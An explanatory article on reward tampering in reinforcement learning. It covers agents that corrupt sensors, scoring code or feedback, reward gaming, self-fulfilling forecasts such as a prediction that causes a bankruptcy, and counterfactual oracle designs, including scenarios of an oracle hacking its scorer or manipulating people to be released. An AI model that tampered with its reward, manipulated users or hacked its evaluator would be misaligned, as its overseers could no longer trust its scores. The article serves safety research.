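# Reward tampering: how an agent can take over its training signal or change the world to make its task easier

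## What is the reward channel, and what counts as tampering with it?

Reward tampering occurs when a learning system inappropriately influences the process that produces its own training signal. This signal, called the reward, is a number that should measure how well the system does its job. Training makes the system repeat whatever has led to a high reward. If the system's actions can affect the process that produces the reward, interfering with that process may produce a higher reward than doing the job. In a related problem, the system changes the world to make a good score easier to get, without interfering with that process. For example, a published forecast of bankruptcy can cause the bankruptcy.

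### How reinforcement learning works

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Everything outside the agent is called the environment. At each time step, the agent gets some information about the environment's current state and takes an action. The environment then moves to a new state, and the agent receives a reward. A policy is the rule that links states to actions. A chess program's policy picks a move for each position, and its reward might be 1 for a win and 0 for anything else. An episode is a bounded period of interaction, such as a single game, over which the rewards are added up. Training adjusts the policy to increase the expected total, R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₘ for an episode of m steps, by making choices that tend to precede high totals more likely and the others less likely.

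This picture leaves open where the reward comes from. In their standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning*, Sutton and Barto place the computation of reward in the environment because the agent cannot change it arbitrarily. In the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, they draw the boundary between agent and environment closer to the agent than the edge of its physical body. A robot's motors and sensors belong to the environment, and so do its rewards, even if a chip inside the robot computes them. This convention is sensible, but an agent that cannot change its reward arbitrarily may still be able to influence it, because the agent acts on the environment. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) points out that an agent with a broad enough range of actions could interfere with whatever implements its reward. For example, an agent playing a board game could tamper with the sensor that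 counts the score.

### From a parcel to a policy update

Suppose a company trains a robot to deliver parcels in an apartment building. Each episode lasts one working day, and each point of reward passes through the following steps.

1. The robot sets down a parcel at flat 12. The company cares about this event, and bringing it about is the robot's job.
2. A camera on the robot photographs the doorstep. The robot carries the camera, so it can turn it, dirty it or hold something in front of it.
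3. A program examines the photograph and issues one point if it shows a parcel at the right door. A robot with access to the building's network might be able to change the program.
4. Residents rate their deliveries, and each week the company uses the ratings to retrain the program. The robot meets the residents daily. It can please them, pester them or fail to pass on a complaint.
5. A log file stores the points. With write access the robot could enter points that no program ever issued.
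6. At night a training algorithm reads the log and adjusts the robot's policy. Any interference with that reading changes how the robot behaves the next day.

Steps 2 to 5 make up the reward process, which turns events in the world into the number the agent trains on. The reward channel is the last part of that process, the path by which the finished number reaches the agent or its training algorithm. In this example, it runs through the log file to the nightly update.

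How easily an agent can reach these parts depends on its abilities and on the engineering. An agent can sometimes reach the program through the moves it makes in a game. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, describe a bug in some versions of Super Mario that lets a player run arbitrary code by making a particular sequence of moves. A capable agent could use this bug to set the score directly. Tampering through people is hard to prevent, especially when the agent has to talk to them. Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *REALab*, expect tampering to be harder to avoid when the task requires talking to the supervisor than when it only involves moving inanimate objects, because talking to the supervisor gives the agent practice at influencing them.

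### The signal comes after the output

All of these openings exist because the reward is produced after the robot acts, in the same building. Many machine-learning systems work differently. For example, a classifier might learn to recognise damaged parcels from 50,000 photographs, each of which a person has already labelled "damaged" or "intact". The training algorithm compares the classifier's answer for each photograph with the stored label, then adjusts the classifier's parameters slightly to bring its answer closer to the label. Bad labels may teach the classifier the wrong thing, but its answers cannot alter the labels, because the labels already existed and the answers are used only for the comparison.

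Now the company uses the same classifier in a warehouse. Staff see its output on a screen, look at the parcel and record their own judgement, which becomes a label for the next round of training. Staff in a hurry will often agree with the screen, so the classifier's outputs affect the labels that later train it, even though nobody has changed its code. Training that continues on the consequences of a system's own outputs is called online training.

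Tampering is clearest in the online case, and Everitt and colleagues build their formal analysis on it. Training entirely on data collected beforehand removes most or all of the opportunity to tamper, as Kumar and colleagues note, but they expect real deployments to alternate between collecting data, learning and acting, which lets the agent influence its training again. Isolating the reward channel also helps. In an ordinary simulator, nothing in the simulated world can affect the channel that carries the reward to the agent, and a robotics laboratory can keep the computer that calculates rewards out of the robot's reach. The simulation platform REALab deliberately removes this isolation. It stores the reward as the distance between two blocks in a simulated room, so an agent that pushes a block changes the reward it then reads.

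### Observed reward and intended reward

The observed reward is what the agent actually receives. The intended reward is what it would receive if the reward process measured what the designers want. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, a conference paper of 2017, connect the two with a corruption function C, which may differ from state to state:

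observed reward in state s = C_s(intended reward in state s)

When the process works, C_s returns its input unchanged. In their example, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor. In the shower state, C_s turns every value into 1, so the robot receives the maximum reward at each step while cleaning nothing. Ordinary training favours the shower because it relies only on the observed reward and has no way to tell that this reward is false.

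A faulty sensor, a badly written rule and a hijacked channel all produce a gap, and Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues group them together as reward corruption. The formula doesn't distinguish between these causes, so a designer needs more information to decide what to repair.

### Tampering and gaming

In reward-function tampering, the agent changes the program that computes the reward, or the feedback that trains it. The delivery robot might edit the scoring program so that every photograph earns a hundred points. Or it might withhold complaints, so that the weekly retraining produces a program that accepts parcels dumped in the stairwell. Everitt and colleagues call the second method feedback tampering and class it as reward-function tampering, because either way the robot is rewarded by a rule its designers did not intend. In their notation, the observed reward R(Sₜ; Θₜ) and the intended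 reward R(Sₜ; Θ*) differ only in Θ, the settings of the reward rule, while Sₜ, the state at time t, is the same in both.

Input tampering falsifies the information the reward rule uses but leaves the rule itself unchanged. Suppose the robot tapes a picture of a parcel outside flat 12 over its camera lens. The program runs exactly as written and issues the point. If the robot also steers by that camera, it has a reason not to do this, because the picture blocks the view it needs to get around. Adding a second camera only for scoring removes that restraint, even though it looks like careful engineering.

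An agent can game its reward without interfering with anything. The scoring program gives a point for each photograph of a parcel at the right door, but nobody thought to require a new parcel each time. So the robot lifts the parcel, puts it down again and takes another photograph. The photographs are genuine, the program is intact and the log is correct. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues cite a real agent that did much the same in a boat-racing game. It circled in a small lagoon, hitting the same targets repeatedly, and scored highly while losing every race.

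*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) argues that a better reward model can in principle cure gaming, whereas tampering bypasses or changes the reward model. A line of code that demands a new parcel would stop the lifting trick, but not a robot that can rewrite the line. Kumar and colleagues express this difference through standard reinforcement learning's assumption that feedback is both accurate, meaning that what the designers supply represents what they want, and secure, meaning that it reaches the agent unaltered. Gaming exploits inaccurate feedback, and tampering exploits insecure feedback.

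The definitions of tampering do not require the agent to plan it. If a muddy short cut splashes the lens and the blurred photographs happen to pass the program's check, training will reinforce the short cut just as it would reinforce a deliberate trick. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that they have no principled way to distinguish active tampering from a failure to maintain the feedback mechanism. They measure the difference between the value that the supervisor's side writes into a pair of blocks and the value the agent reads from them.

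### Where the reward process ends

The borders between these categories depend on what the designers assumed. Everitt and colleagues make this explicit: the designers expect the implemented rule to match the intended one, at least eventually, provided certain conditions hold, and an agent tampers with the rule when it causes one of those conditions to fail. Their example is a small grid on which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The reward at each step is

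θ_diamond × (diamonds in the goal area) + θ_rock × (rocks in the goal area)

and two floor tiles hold the multipliers θ. Stepping on a tile flips its multiplier between −1 and +1. The designers want diamonds and no rocks, so the intended values are +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks. An agent that sets both to +1 and brings in one diamond and two rocks observes a reward of 3 per step, where the intended reward is −1.

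Mathematically, this is a game in which some tiles raise later payoffs, and stepping on them is good play. Stepping on them counts as tampering only because the designers regard the tiles as their reward function and assumed the agent would leave them alone. So we can't tell whether the agent tampered from its moves and the rules of the grid alone.

The boundary of input tampering is also unclear. Designers expect a robot's camera view to change when the robot turns, but a change starts to look like tampering when the image relates to the scene in a way they didn't anticipate. In one experiment, a robotic gripper learned to place itself between the camera and an object so that it appeared to have grasped the object. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) lists this as exploiting a loophole, separate from manipulating the measurement process. It could equally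 be called input tampering if valid scoring requires a clear view of the object. Everitt and colleagues describe input tampering as a special kind of gaming, in which the scoring rule gives a wrong result because its input is false, so the categories overlap even in their own scheme. Kumar and colleagues give an even milder case, in which a software assistant enlarges the text on a user's screen. This is ordinary help, but it also makes part of the satisfaction survey harder to notice.

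### "Reward hacking" and "wireheading"

Writers use the common names for these problems loosely. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* uses "reward hacking" in its widest sense, to mean any way of obtaining unintended reward, whether by gaming or by tampering. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues record an older use, in which it meant seizing the reward signal itself. *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off Earth Autonomy* (2026) uses the term in nearly the opposite sense, for exploiting flawed proxies as distinct from controlling the signal. A report that a model "reward-hacked" its task, without further detail, therefore doesn't establish whether the model interfered with the reward process.

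The term "wireheading" comes from science fiction, where a wirehead is a person addicted to electric current delivered through a brain implant. The fiction draws on an experiment by Olds and Milner (1954), described in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions of rat brain*. According to *The Convergence Model of Brain Reward Circuitry*, Olds noticed that a rat kept returning to the place where it had received deep brain stimulation. The experimenters then built a device that let the rat switch on the current itself, and the rat did so energetically and persistently. *Dopamine and Beyond* reports that rats will choose this stimulation over food and water.

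Papers differ on what "wireheading" means when applied to machines. *AIXIjs* (2017), which describes a software demonstration of idealised learning agents, uses it for taking control of the reward signal, the sensors or both. The main example in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) is an agent that modifies its reward sensor to always report 1. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) restricts wireheading to rewriting the source code of the reward function, and lists feedback tampering and input tampering separately.

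### A true score in an altered world

Suppose now that the delivery company scores its robot on the share of parcels that arrive within an hour, and that an episode lasts a year. Deliveries to the top floor are slow, so the robot leaves them until last every day. After a few months, the top-floor residents start collecting their parcels from the post office instead. From then on, the robot delivers every remaining parcel on time. Its score is perfect and accurate, and an engineer who inspected the camera, the program and the log would find nothing wrong.

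A critic could fairly call the delivery robot's behavior gaming, since a better rule would have penalized it for the lost customers. The bankruptcy forecast is harder to call gaming, because a rule that rewards accurate forecasts measures accuracy correctly. The forecast was accurate, and the harm lies in how it came to be accurate.

Changing the world to make a task easier is harder to separate from tampering when the people the agent changes are also its judges. Kumar and colleagues imagine a personal assistant that learns from its user's ratings. If it gets the user hooked on addictive games, the user's wishes become easier to predict and satisfy, and the ratings rise. They count this as tampering because they define the intended reward by the user's idealised preferences before any manipulation, so a shift in the user's preferences corrupts the feedback. If the designers had instead wanted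 the assistant to satisfy whatever the user currently wants, the same ratings would be correct, and the assistant would have changed the user rather than corrupted the feedback.

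## How can a prediction cause the bankruptcy it predicts?

A forecast can change the event it describes if people hear it and act on it. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) discusses a question-answering system whose only goal is to answer queries correctly. A user asks it for the price of a stock one week from now. People who learn the answer will trade on it and move the price, so the answer may turn out wrong even if it would have been right had nobody heard it. In the paper's more worrying case, a respected system predicts that a company will go bankrupt within a week. Investors and other stakeholders may then lose confidence in the company, which may cause it to fail. For example, a bank that believes the forecast has good reason to call in its loan before the other lenders do.

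The bankruptcy forecast is a self-fulfilling prediction, because publishing it makes it true or more likely. A self-defeating prediction becomes false or less likely once people know about it. In the Bible, for example, Jonah announces the destruction of Nineveh, the inhabitants repent, and the city survives.

Question-answering systems have some appeal as a safe form of AI because they affect the world only through their answers and their designers can leave out long-term goals. But the system earns its reward when its answer matches the state of the world a week later, and the answer helps determine that state. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues say that an agent has an intervention incentive on part of its environment if controlling that part would let it earn more expected reward. They prove that a system in this setup can have an intervention incentive on the state of the world. Whether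 a particular forecaster gains by causing a bankruptcy depends on how people react to the forecast and how its score works.

### When the outcome comes after publication

Like the warehouse classifier, a forecaster learns online if a company publishes the forecaster's predictions, waits for the outcomes and then trains the forecaster on them. The forecaster can then lower its loss, the penalty that training is meant to reduce, by tampering with the score or by pushing the world towards outcomes that are easier to predict.

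Dai (2019), in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, counts self-confirming predictions as a form of reward hacking. Dai proposes isolating the forecast until it is time to score it, so that the forecaster has no causal influence on the training label. (A counterfactual oracle does this by scoring only answers that nobody reads.) Alex Turner objected in the comments that a physical system computes the loss, and the forecaster's output can affect physical systems. Isolating the forecast from its readers keeps it from making itself true, but the scoring machinery still needs protection.

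### A worked example

The numbers here are only an illustration. Suppose an influential system publishes the probability that a certain company will go bankrupt within a week. If the figure is below 50%, lenders ignore it and the chance of bankruptcy stays at 10%. If the figure is 50% or more, they pull out and the chance rises to 98%. A week later, the system's loss is the squared error (p − y)², where p is the forecast and y is 1 if the company went bankrupt and 0 if it didn't. The expected losses are:

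reporting 10%: 0.10 × (0.10 − 1)² + 0.90 × (0.10 − 0)² = 0.09

reporting 98%: 0.98 × (0.98 − 1)² + 0.02 × (0.98 − 0)² = 0.0196

Both forecasts are accurate, in the sense that each gives the true probability of bankruptcy once it is published. If each were published for 100 companies in the same situation, about 10 would fail after the first forecast and about 98 after the second. Comparing forecasts with outcomes would reveal no error in either, but the second has less than a quarter of the first's loss. Training that lowers expected loss therefore favours the harmful forecast.

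Suppose the system has a third option, which is to break into the database and rewrite its recorded score. If the break-in succeeds, the loss is 0. If it fails, the loss is 1, the worst possible squared error. The expected loss of a break-in then equals its chance of failure, so a break-in beats the 98% forecast only if that chance is below 1.96%, and beats the 10% forecast if the chance is below 9%.

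Suppose a break-in fails 1% of the time and engineers improve the database's security until it fails 5% of the time. The system's best option changes from the break-in to the 98% forecast, so the engineers have protected the record but the company still goes bankrupt. If the system's forecasts had no influence on lenders, the break-in would still be the best option at a 5% failure rate, and the engineers would have to raise that rate above 9%.

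### Why a proper scoring rule loses its guarantee

Squared error is considered a good way to reward honest forecasts because it is a strictly proper scoring rule. Under such a rule, a forecaster who believes an event has probability q gets the best expected score only by reporting q. (If a rule is merely proper, other reports can tie with the honest one.) Another strictly proper rule is the logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. With its sign reversed, it is the loss that developers use to train language models on text.

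The guarantee assumes that the forecast has no effect on what it predicts. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) points out that most existing work makes this assumption. In a 1956 paper, McCarthy explicitly assumed that neither the forecaster nor the client could influence the event.

The role of the assumption is easy to see for squared error. If the true probability is q, the expected loss of reporting p is

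(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The first term measures how far the forecast p is from the true probability q. The second measures how unpredictable the event is, and is largest when q is 0.5 and zero when q is 0 or 1. When q is fixed, the forecaster can reduce only the first term, by reporting p = q. When q depends on p, the forecaster can also reduce the second. In the worked example, the first term is zero for both forecasts, so the difference between 0.09 and 0.0196 comes entirely from the second term.

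Squared error therefore does not reward bankruptcy itself. If the alarming forecast raised the chance of bankruptcy only to 90%, both accurate forecasts would have an expected loss of 0.09. If it raised the chance to 60%, the alarming forecast would do worse, with an expected loss of 0.24. The danger is greatest where a forecaster can make an uncertain outcome nearly certain.

Self-defeating predictions cause a different problem. Suppose a company will fail with probability 80% unless somebody raises the alarm, and a published forecast of 50% or more brings a rescue that cuts the probability to 5%. No published forecast can be accurate, because any forecast below 50% leaves the probability at 80% and any other lowers it to 5%. The forecaster does best by publishing exactly 50%, for an expected loss of 0.25, which is what it would get by saying 50% about everything. An unpublished 80% forecast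 would have an expected loss of only 0.16, so the forecaster scores worse for giving the warning that saves the company.

### Fixed points

*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) works out what happens for scoring rules in general. A forecast is performative if it can influence its outcome. The paper describes this influence with a function f, where f(p) is the probability the forecaster assigns to the outcome after publishing the forecast p. The forecaster knows f, but the person who set the scoring rule doesn't.

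A forecast is a fixed point if f(p) = p. The paper uses fixed points as its standard of honesty because readers can rely on a forecast that remains correct after publication. The first bankruptcy example has two fixed points, 10% and 98%. The rescue example has none, because the lenders' reaction jumps at 50%. If the reaction is continuous, there is always at least one fixed point. There is exactly one if any change in the forecast also changes the probability by at most a fixed fraction, less than 1, of the change in the forecast.

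Perdomo and colleagues introduced two further ideas in 2020, in work on models whose use changes the data they are trying to predict. Here they are for forecasts, with S(p, q) as the expected score of reporting p when the probability is q:

- A forecast is performatively optimal if it maximises S(p, f(p)). The forecaster takes its own influence into account and picks the report with the best expected score overall.
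- A forecast is performatively stable if no other report would score better against the probability f(p) that this forecast causes. The comparison holds f(p) still while the report varies.

Suppose that publishing a forecast p makes the probability of bankruptcy f(p). Under a strictly proper scoring rule, reporting f(p) gives the best expected score against that probability, so every stable forecast is a fixed point, where f(p) = p. In the first bankruptcy example, 10% and 98% are both stable, but only 98% is optimal, meaning that it has the highest expected score when the forecast's own effect on the outcome is included.

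### How inaccurate can the best-scoring forecast be?

A performatively optimal forecast need not be accurate. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, for any strictly proper scoring rule, there are situations with exactly one fixed point in which some other report scores better. A designer who restricts the system to questions with a single harmless fixed point therefore can't be sure it will report that fixed point.

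Suppose the lenders' reaction is gradual, with f(p) = 0.525 + 0.25p, so that every 4 percentage points added to the forecast add 1 point to the chance of bankruptcy. The only fixed point is 70%, with an expected squared error of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. If the forecaster publishes 80% instead, the chance rises to 72.5%, and the expected loss is

(0.80 − 0.725)² + 0.725 × 0.275 = 0.205

By exaggerating, the forecaster loses about 0.006 in accuracy but gains about 0.011 in predictability. A forecast of 80% scores best, even though it overstates the true probability by 7.5 points.

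The size of the error follows from a general condition. Every proper scoring rule corresponds to a convex function G, where G(p) is the expected score for honestly reporting p. Let g be the slope of G and g′ its curvature. For a yes-or-no event, a smooth reaction and an optimal forecast strictly between 0 and 1,

p − f(p) = f′(p) × g(p) / g′(p)

The factor f′(p) measures how strongly the forecast influences the outcome. The slope g(p) measures how much the forecaster gains when the outcome's probability changes, and the curvature g′(p) measures how sharply its score falls when it misreports. For squared error, g(p) / g′(p) is p − 0.5, so the example gives 0.25 × 0.30 = 0.075, as before.

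Under the general bound in Oesterheld and colleagues, which also covers forecasts over many outcomes, the inaccuracy is at most the influence times the slope, divided by the curvature. If the influence never exceeds some L below 1, the distance to the fixed point is at most this bound divided by 1 − L. In the example, that limit is 0.075 / 0.75 = 0.10, exactly the gap between 80% and 70%.

The optimal forecast is accurate only if the right-hand side of the equation is exactly zero. The paper proves that if f is drawn from a suitably smooth and spread-out random distribution, with probability 1 no fixed point short of certainty is optimal. The 98% forecast in the first example is an exception because lenders there react only to whether the forecast is above or below 50%. Small changes to a 98% forecast don't affect them, so f′ is zero.

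The paper's own example is a newspaper whose AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers use the prediction when they decide whether to withdraw their money, and the probability of a run is

f(p) = p − 1.5 × (p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

This function has fixed points at 10%, 60% and 90%. Under squared error, the best-scoring report is 100%, which pushes the true chance of a run to 94.6% and has an expected loss of 0.054. The honest forecasts of 10% and 90% each have an expected loss of 0.09. The newspaper therefore announces that a run is certain, although there is about a one in twenty chance that it won't happen.

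In the paper's simulations with a standard form of squared error, forecasts were commonly wrong by more than 5 to 10%. The simulations used a toy model of influence, so they don't show how far a published forecast would move a real market. They suggest that the error can be non-negligible when the influence is moderate.

### Changing the score

The equation for the error also implies that a designer can reduce the error by choosing a scoring rule whose slope is small relative to its curvature. For yes-or-no questions with bounded influence, Oesterheld and colleagues show that suitable rules bring the optimal report as close to a fixed point as the designer likes.

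For example, the rule built from G(p) = e^(−10p) has g / g′ = −0.1 everywhere. With the gradual reaction above, the best report under this rule is about 66.7% and the true probability is about 69.2%, so the error shrinks from 7.5 points to 2.5. In the first bankruptcy example, this rule also makes the forecaster choose 10% over 98%, because the score for an honest forecast falls as bankruptcy becomes more likely.

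Under this rule, the forecaster still has a stake in the outcome. The designer chooses which outcome the forecaster prefers, and so has to know beforehand which one is bad. The rule also penalises misreporting thousands of times more weakly near 98% than near 10%, so it does little to keep a forecaster accurate about companies that are failing. Nor does the rule extend to questions with more than two possible outcomes, such as which range next week's stock price will fall in. The paper proves that no scoring rule can make its bounds arbitrarily small for such questions.

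*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) studies yes-or-no forecasts in a model that includes audits. Strictly proper scoring rules fail to deter manipulation in this model too, but a simple class of other rules does.

### Scoring forecasters against each other

Rubi Hudson, one of Oesterheld's co-authors, later worked on a different proposal, which scores competing predictors against each other. The arithmetic of squared error shows why this might help. Let two forecasters report a and b, and pay the first one the second one's loss minus its own. Both losses contain the same term for unpredictability, q(1 − q), so it cancels. The first forecaster's expected payment is

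(b − q)² − (a − q)²

Making the world more predictable now helps both forecasters equally, and neither gains an advantage from it.

The forecaster may still gain by making its rival wrong. In the first bankruptcy example, imagine that lenders react to the average of two forecasts and the second forecaster reports 10%. If the first forecaster agrees, its payment is zero. If it reports 98%, the average is 54%, the lenders pull out and the chance of bankruptcy becomes 98%. The first forecaster is then right and its rival is badly wrong. Its expected payment is 0.88², or about 0.77, so competition has made the harmful forecast more attractive than it was before.

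The scheme does better when forecasts affect the world only by informing somebody's decision. Suppose a company's board must either sell a factory or take out a loan, and each of two forecasters tells the board the probability of bankruptcy under each option. Only the forecasts for the option the board chooses are scored. Once the board has chosen, the probability of bankruptcy no longer depends on what the forecasters said. If the second forecaster reports honestly, the first one's expected score is at most zero, and it can reach zero by being honest too. It therefore has no incentive to steer the board towards either option. An ordinary proper scoring rule would reward it for steering the board towards whichever option was easier to predict.

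This argument holds only if nobody outside the boardroom reacts to the forecasts, so it doesn't cover the panic among lenders discussed at the start. The two forecasters must also have the same information. If the first knew more about the loan than its rival, it would expect to win whenever the board chose the loan, so it would have a reason to steer the board toward it.

### Selection without a plan

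So far the forecaster has been an ideal reasoner who knows how lenders will react and calculates the best report. A trained system can end up making the same forecasts without knowing that lenders exist.

Suppose a company runs many forecasting programs, each on its own set of firms. Every quarter it keeps the programs with the lowest average loss and replaces the rest with slightly altered copies of them. A few programs happen to overstate the risk of bankruptcy. When their forecasts exceed 50%, lenders stop lending, bankruptcies follow and the programs' losses drop. After enough rounds, most of the remaining programs overstate the risk. In the relevant respect, they may differ from the other programs by only a single number in a formula, and nothing in any of the programs represents lenders or a plan to frighten them. Reinforcement learning can have the same effect, because it also reinforces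 whatever has scored well.

Ordinary supervised training works differently, even if it takes place online. It treats the recorded outcome as a fixed label and calculates how a slightly different forecast would have scored against it. The calculation leaves out the possibility that a different forecast would have led to a different outcome. In the first bankruptcy example, the starting forecast determines which stable forecast the system reaches. If it starts at 10%, about 10% of companies fail and the forecast stays where it is. If it starts at 60%, 98% of them fail and the forecast moves up to 98%.

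With the gradual reaction, retraining a system on the results of its previous forecast moves it from 50% to 65%, then to about 69%, and on towards the honest forecast of 70%, with no tendency to continue to 80%. Oesterheld and colleagues show more generally that repeated retraining of this kind, repeated gradient descent and prediction markets all lead to fixed points or close to them.

The risk therefore depends on the training method. Exaggerated forecasts, like the 80% one, are mainly a risk with methods that compare forecasts by their full consequences. Accurate but self-fulfilling forecasts are a risk with more methods, including supervised training, which can settle on one by accident and then has no error in the data to correct.

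In the discussion below Dai's post, Paul Christiano suggests a useful test for unintended optimisation, which is to ask whether the algorithm is more likely to produce a policy with the property in question. The company's quarterly contest is more likely to produce a forecaster that alarms lenders. For supervised training alone, the answer depends on where the system starts. Developers can easily combine the two methods. A company might train ten forecasters on fixed labels, publish all their forecasts for a year, each about different firms, and keep the one with the best record. This final choice favours a forecaster that influenced lenders, even though no training step rewarded any of the ten for doing so.

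## Does scoring only unread answers remove the incentive?

A forecaster can benefit from a self-fulfilling prediction only if people read the prediction before the outcome arrives. If nobody reads it, it can't affect the outcome, and the forecaster does best by reporting what it believes. An unread forecast is useless, though, so *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposes a design called the counterfactual oracle. People read nearly all of its answers, but it earns reward only in a few randomly chosen episodes when nobody reads the answer.

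Armstrong and O'Rourke wanted a design that would work even in the worst case. They assume that the oracle may be arbitrarily intelligent, and that at least one of its possible answers would lead people to release it from confinement, which would bring it the highest possible reward. An ordinary oracle would then give that answer.

### How an episode runs

1. People ask about a quantity F that somebody can measure later, such as a company's share price in three months.
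2. The oracle gives its answer, o.
3. A random draw decides whether people will read the answer. The oracle can neither predict nor influence the draw, and unread episodes are rare.
4. If the episode is a read one, the oracle gets zero reward and shuts down immediately. Only then do people see the answer.
5. If the episode is unread (the paper calls this an erasure event), nobody ever sees the answer. An automatic system stores it, waits for the outcome, looks up F in a source chosen beforehand and pays the oracle a proper score S(F, o).

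Because of the order of events in step 4, the episode has ended with zero reward before anyone can act on a manipulative answer. The oracle therefore gets no reward even for an answer that would free it.

### Why honesty pays

The reward is R = I × S(F, o), where I is 1 in an unread episode and 0 in a read one. Writing U for the event that the episode is unread, the expected reward for answering o is

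P(U) × E[S(F, o) | U]

The oracle can't change P(U), so it does best by making the second factor as large as possible. Take squared error with its sign reversed as the score, and let m be the expected value of F given that nobody reads the answer. Then

E[−(F − o)² | U] = −(o − m)² − Var(F | U)

These are the same inaccuracy and unpredictability terms as before, but an unread answer affects neither m nor the variance. The oracle can therefore improve only the inaccuracy term, and its best answer is o = m. This holds for any nonzero P(U), however small.

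In the first bankruptcy example, the chance of failure stays at 10% if nobody reads the forecast. Reporting 10% then has an expected loss of 0.09, while the harmful forecast of 98% has an expected loss of about 0.86 and so no longer has an advantage.

The design also fixes the rescue example. The oracle reports an 80% risk, which is what the company faces if nobody raises the alarm. People read the report, and the resulting rescue cuts the risk to 5%. The forecast turns out to be badly wrong, as its readers would want. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) makes the general point that we would like risk forecasts to prevent what they predict.

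The argument holds only if the oracle cannot influence the draw. This score penalizes the oracle for wrong answers in unread episodes but never penalizes it in read ones, so an oracle that could influence the draw would have a reason to get its answers read.

*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) represents the design as a graph whose arrows show what can affect what. The graph contains two copies of the world, one in which people read the answer and one in which they don't. The answer affects the first copy, but the reward depends only on the second. No path leads from the answer through the first copy to the reward, so the agent has no incentive to influence that copy.

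### Twenty-six companies

Armstrong and O'Rourke illustrate the design with a small neural network that predicts the profits of 26 fictional companies. The network has one hidden layer of 128 units, and its input says only which company the question is about. If nobody reads the forecast, company number i makes a profit of 26 − i, so profits run from 25 down to 0. If people do read it, investors and customers react, and the profit becomes

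0.7 × (profit without a forecast) + 0.6 × (forecast)

The network learns only from unread episodes. Armstrong and O'Rourke find that its squared error in unread episodes falls to zero as the number of these episodes grows. Its error in read episodes stays above zero because the network is predicting what would have happened if nobody had seen its forecast.

One company would make 6 without a forecast. The trained oracle forecasts 6, and once people read this, the profit is 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8. A forecast p that stayed correct after publication would have to satisfy p = 4.2 + 0.6p, which gives p = 10.5. The oracle's forecast is therefore free of manipulation but wrong once people read it. By the same formula, every forecast it publishes is too low by 30% of the profit the company would have made without one. If people ask about all 26 companies equally often, the average squared error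 in read episodes should settle at about 19.

How much this matters depends on the question. Reading a weather forecast doesn't change the weather, so the two error curves would be the same. Publishing a forecast of a company's profits can change those profits, so a reader has to treat the answer as a baseline and work out the effect of publication separately.

The experiment is better evidence of the design's drawbacks than of its safety. A network this small, trained to match fixed labels, cannot plan a manipulation, so we learn little about more capable systems from its failure to manipulate anyone.

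### Predicting a person's verdict

Paul Christiano applies the same idea to supervising machines that act. In *Human in counterfactual loop*, he considers a system that makes too many decisions for people to check, such as buying and selling assets. Before each decision, the system flips a coin that lands heads, say, 0.001% of the time. If it lands heads, the system consults a person, who may take hours to reply. Either way, the system predicts what the person would say if consulted and acts on that prediction.

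This approach, called counterfactual oversight, takes much less human time, because one person can supervise many machines and still think carefully about the few cases that come up. Christiano argues that if the system predicts people very well, any failure comes either from a rare prediction error or from a mistake the person would have made too. If it predicts people badly, it will make errors that a person would have caught, but none of its failures will come from a difference between its preferences and the person's. The person still has to answer sometimes, to stay in practice and to provide training data.

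In *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, Christiano describes the method as ordinary supervised learning with an unusual choice of examples. Somebody labels a random subset of the cases the system meets in use, chosen after the system has made its decisions. If the system can't predict which cases will be chosen, it can't distinguish them from the rest, so a system that behaves well on the cases it trains on should also behave well on the others.

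Dai likewise interprets the counterfactual oracle as online supervised learning on randomly selected episodes, with the unread episodes used for training. The label must come from a process the answer can't affect, although the people who produce the label may look at the question. In this version, the algorithm doesn't need to give read episodes a reward of zero, because it can leave them out of training.

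Dai's reading makes the design look practical, but it also weakens the proof, which describes an agent that maximises R. Supervised learning produces a system that has scored well on past unread episodes, and that system might not behave like the agent in the proof when it gets a new question. Most of the objections below concern this difference.

### Can the answer get at the scorer?

Armstrong and O'Rourke claim safety only if nothing can manipulate the automatic scorer. Alex Turner's objection that the scorer is itself a physical system applies here. The oracle's reward depends on the number the scorer produces, so hacking the scorer in an unread episode would earn as much reward as a perfect forecast.

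One reply is that the scorer can be very simple. If the answer is a single number in a memory buffer, and the scorer only subtracts it from another number and squares the result, there is little to attack. Dai suggested that this is much less risky than reinforcement learning or producing the label after somebody has seen the answer. Another participant in the discussion replied to Turner that gradient descent, the usual way to adjust a network's parameters, wouldn't optimise for hacking the scorer.

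This second reply leaves a problem, because training could produce either a system that tries to bring its answer close to the outcome or one that tries to lower the number the scorer reports. The two behave identically until hacking becomes possible, so nobody can tell them apart by their training record. Even the first kind of system might try to change the outcome to match its answer if it found a way to act outside its confinement. The designers need a system that ignores its own influence on the outcome even when it has some, and the discussion ended without a method for producing one. Dai originally wrote that the setup rules out reward hacking, but later added a note that he had changed his mind.

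Dai also raises the threat that, without any tampering by the oracle, a hostile government or another AI system might take control of the source from which the scorer reads outcomes. An oracle that expected this would predict whatever the new controller would record, and its answers might then serve the controller and harm the oracle's users.

### Reward in later episodes

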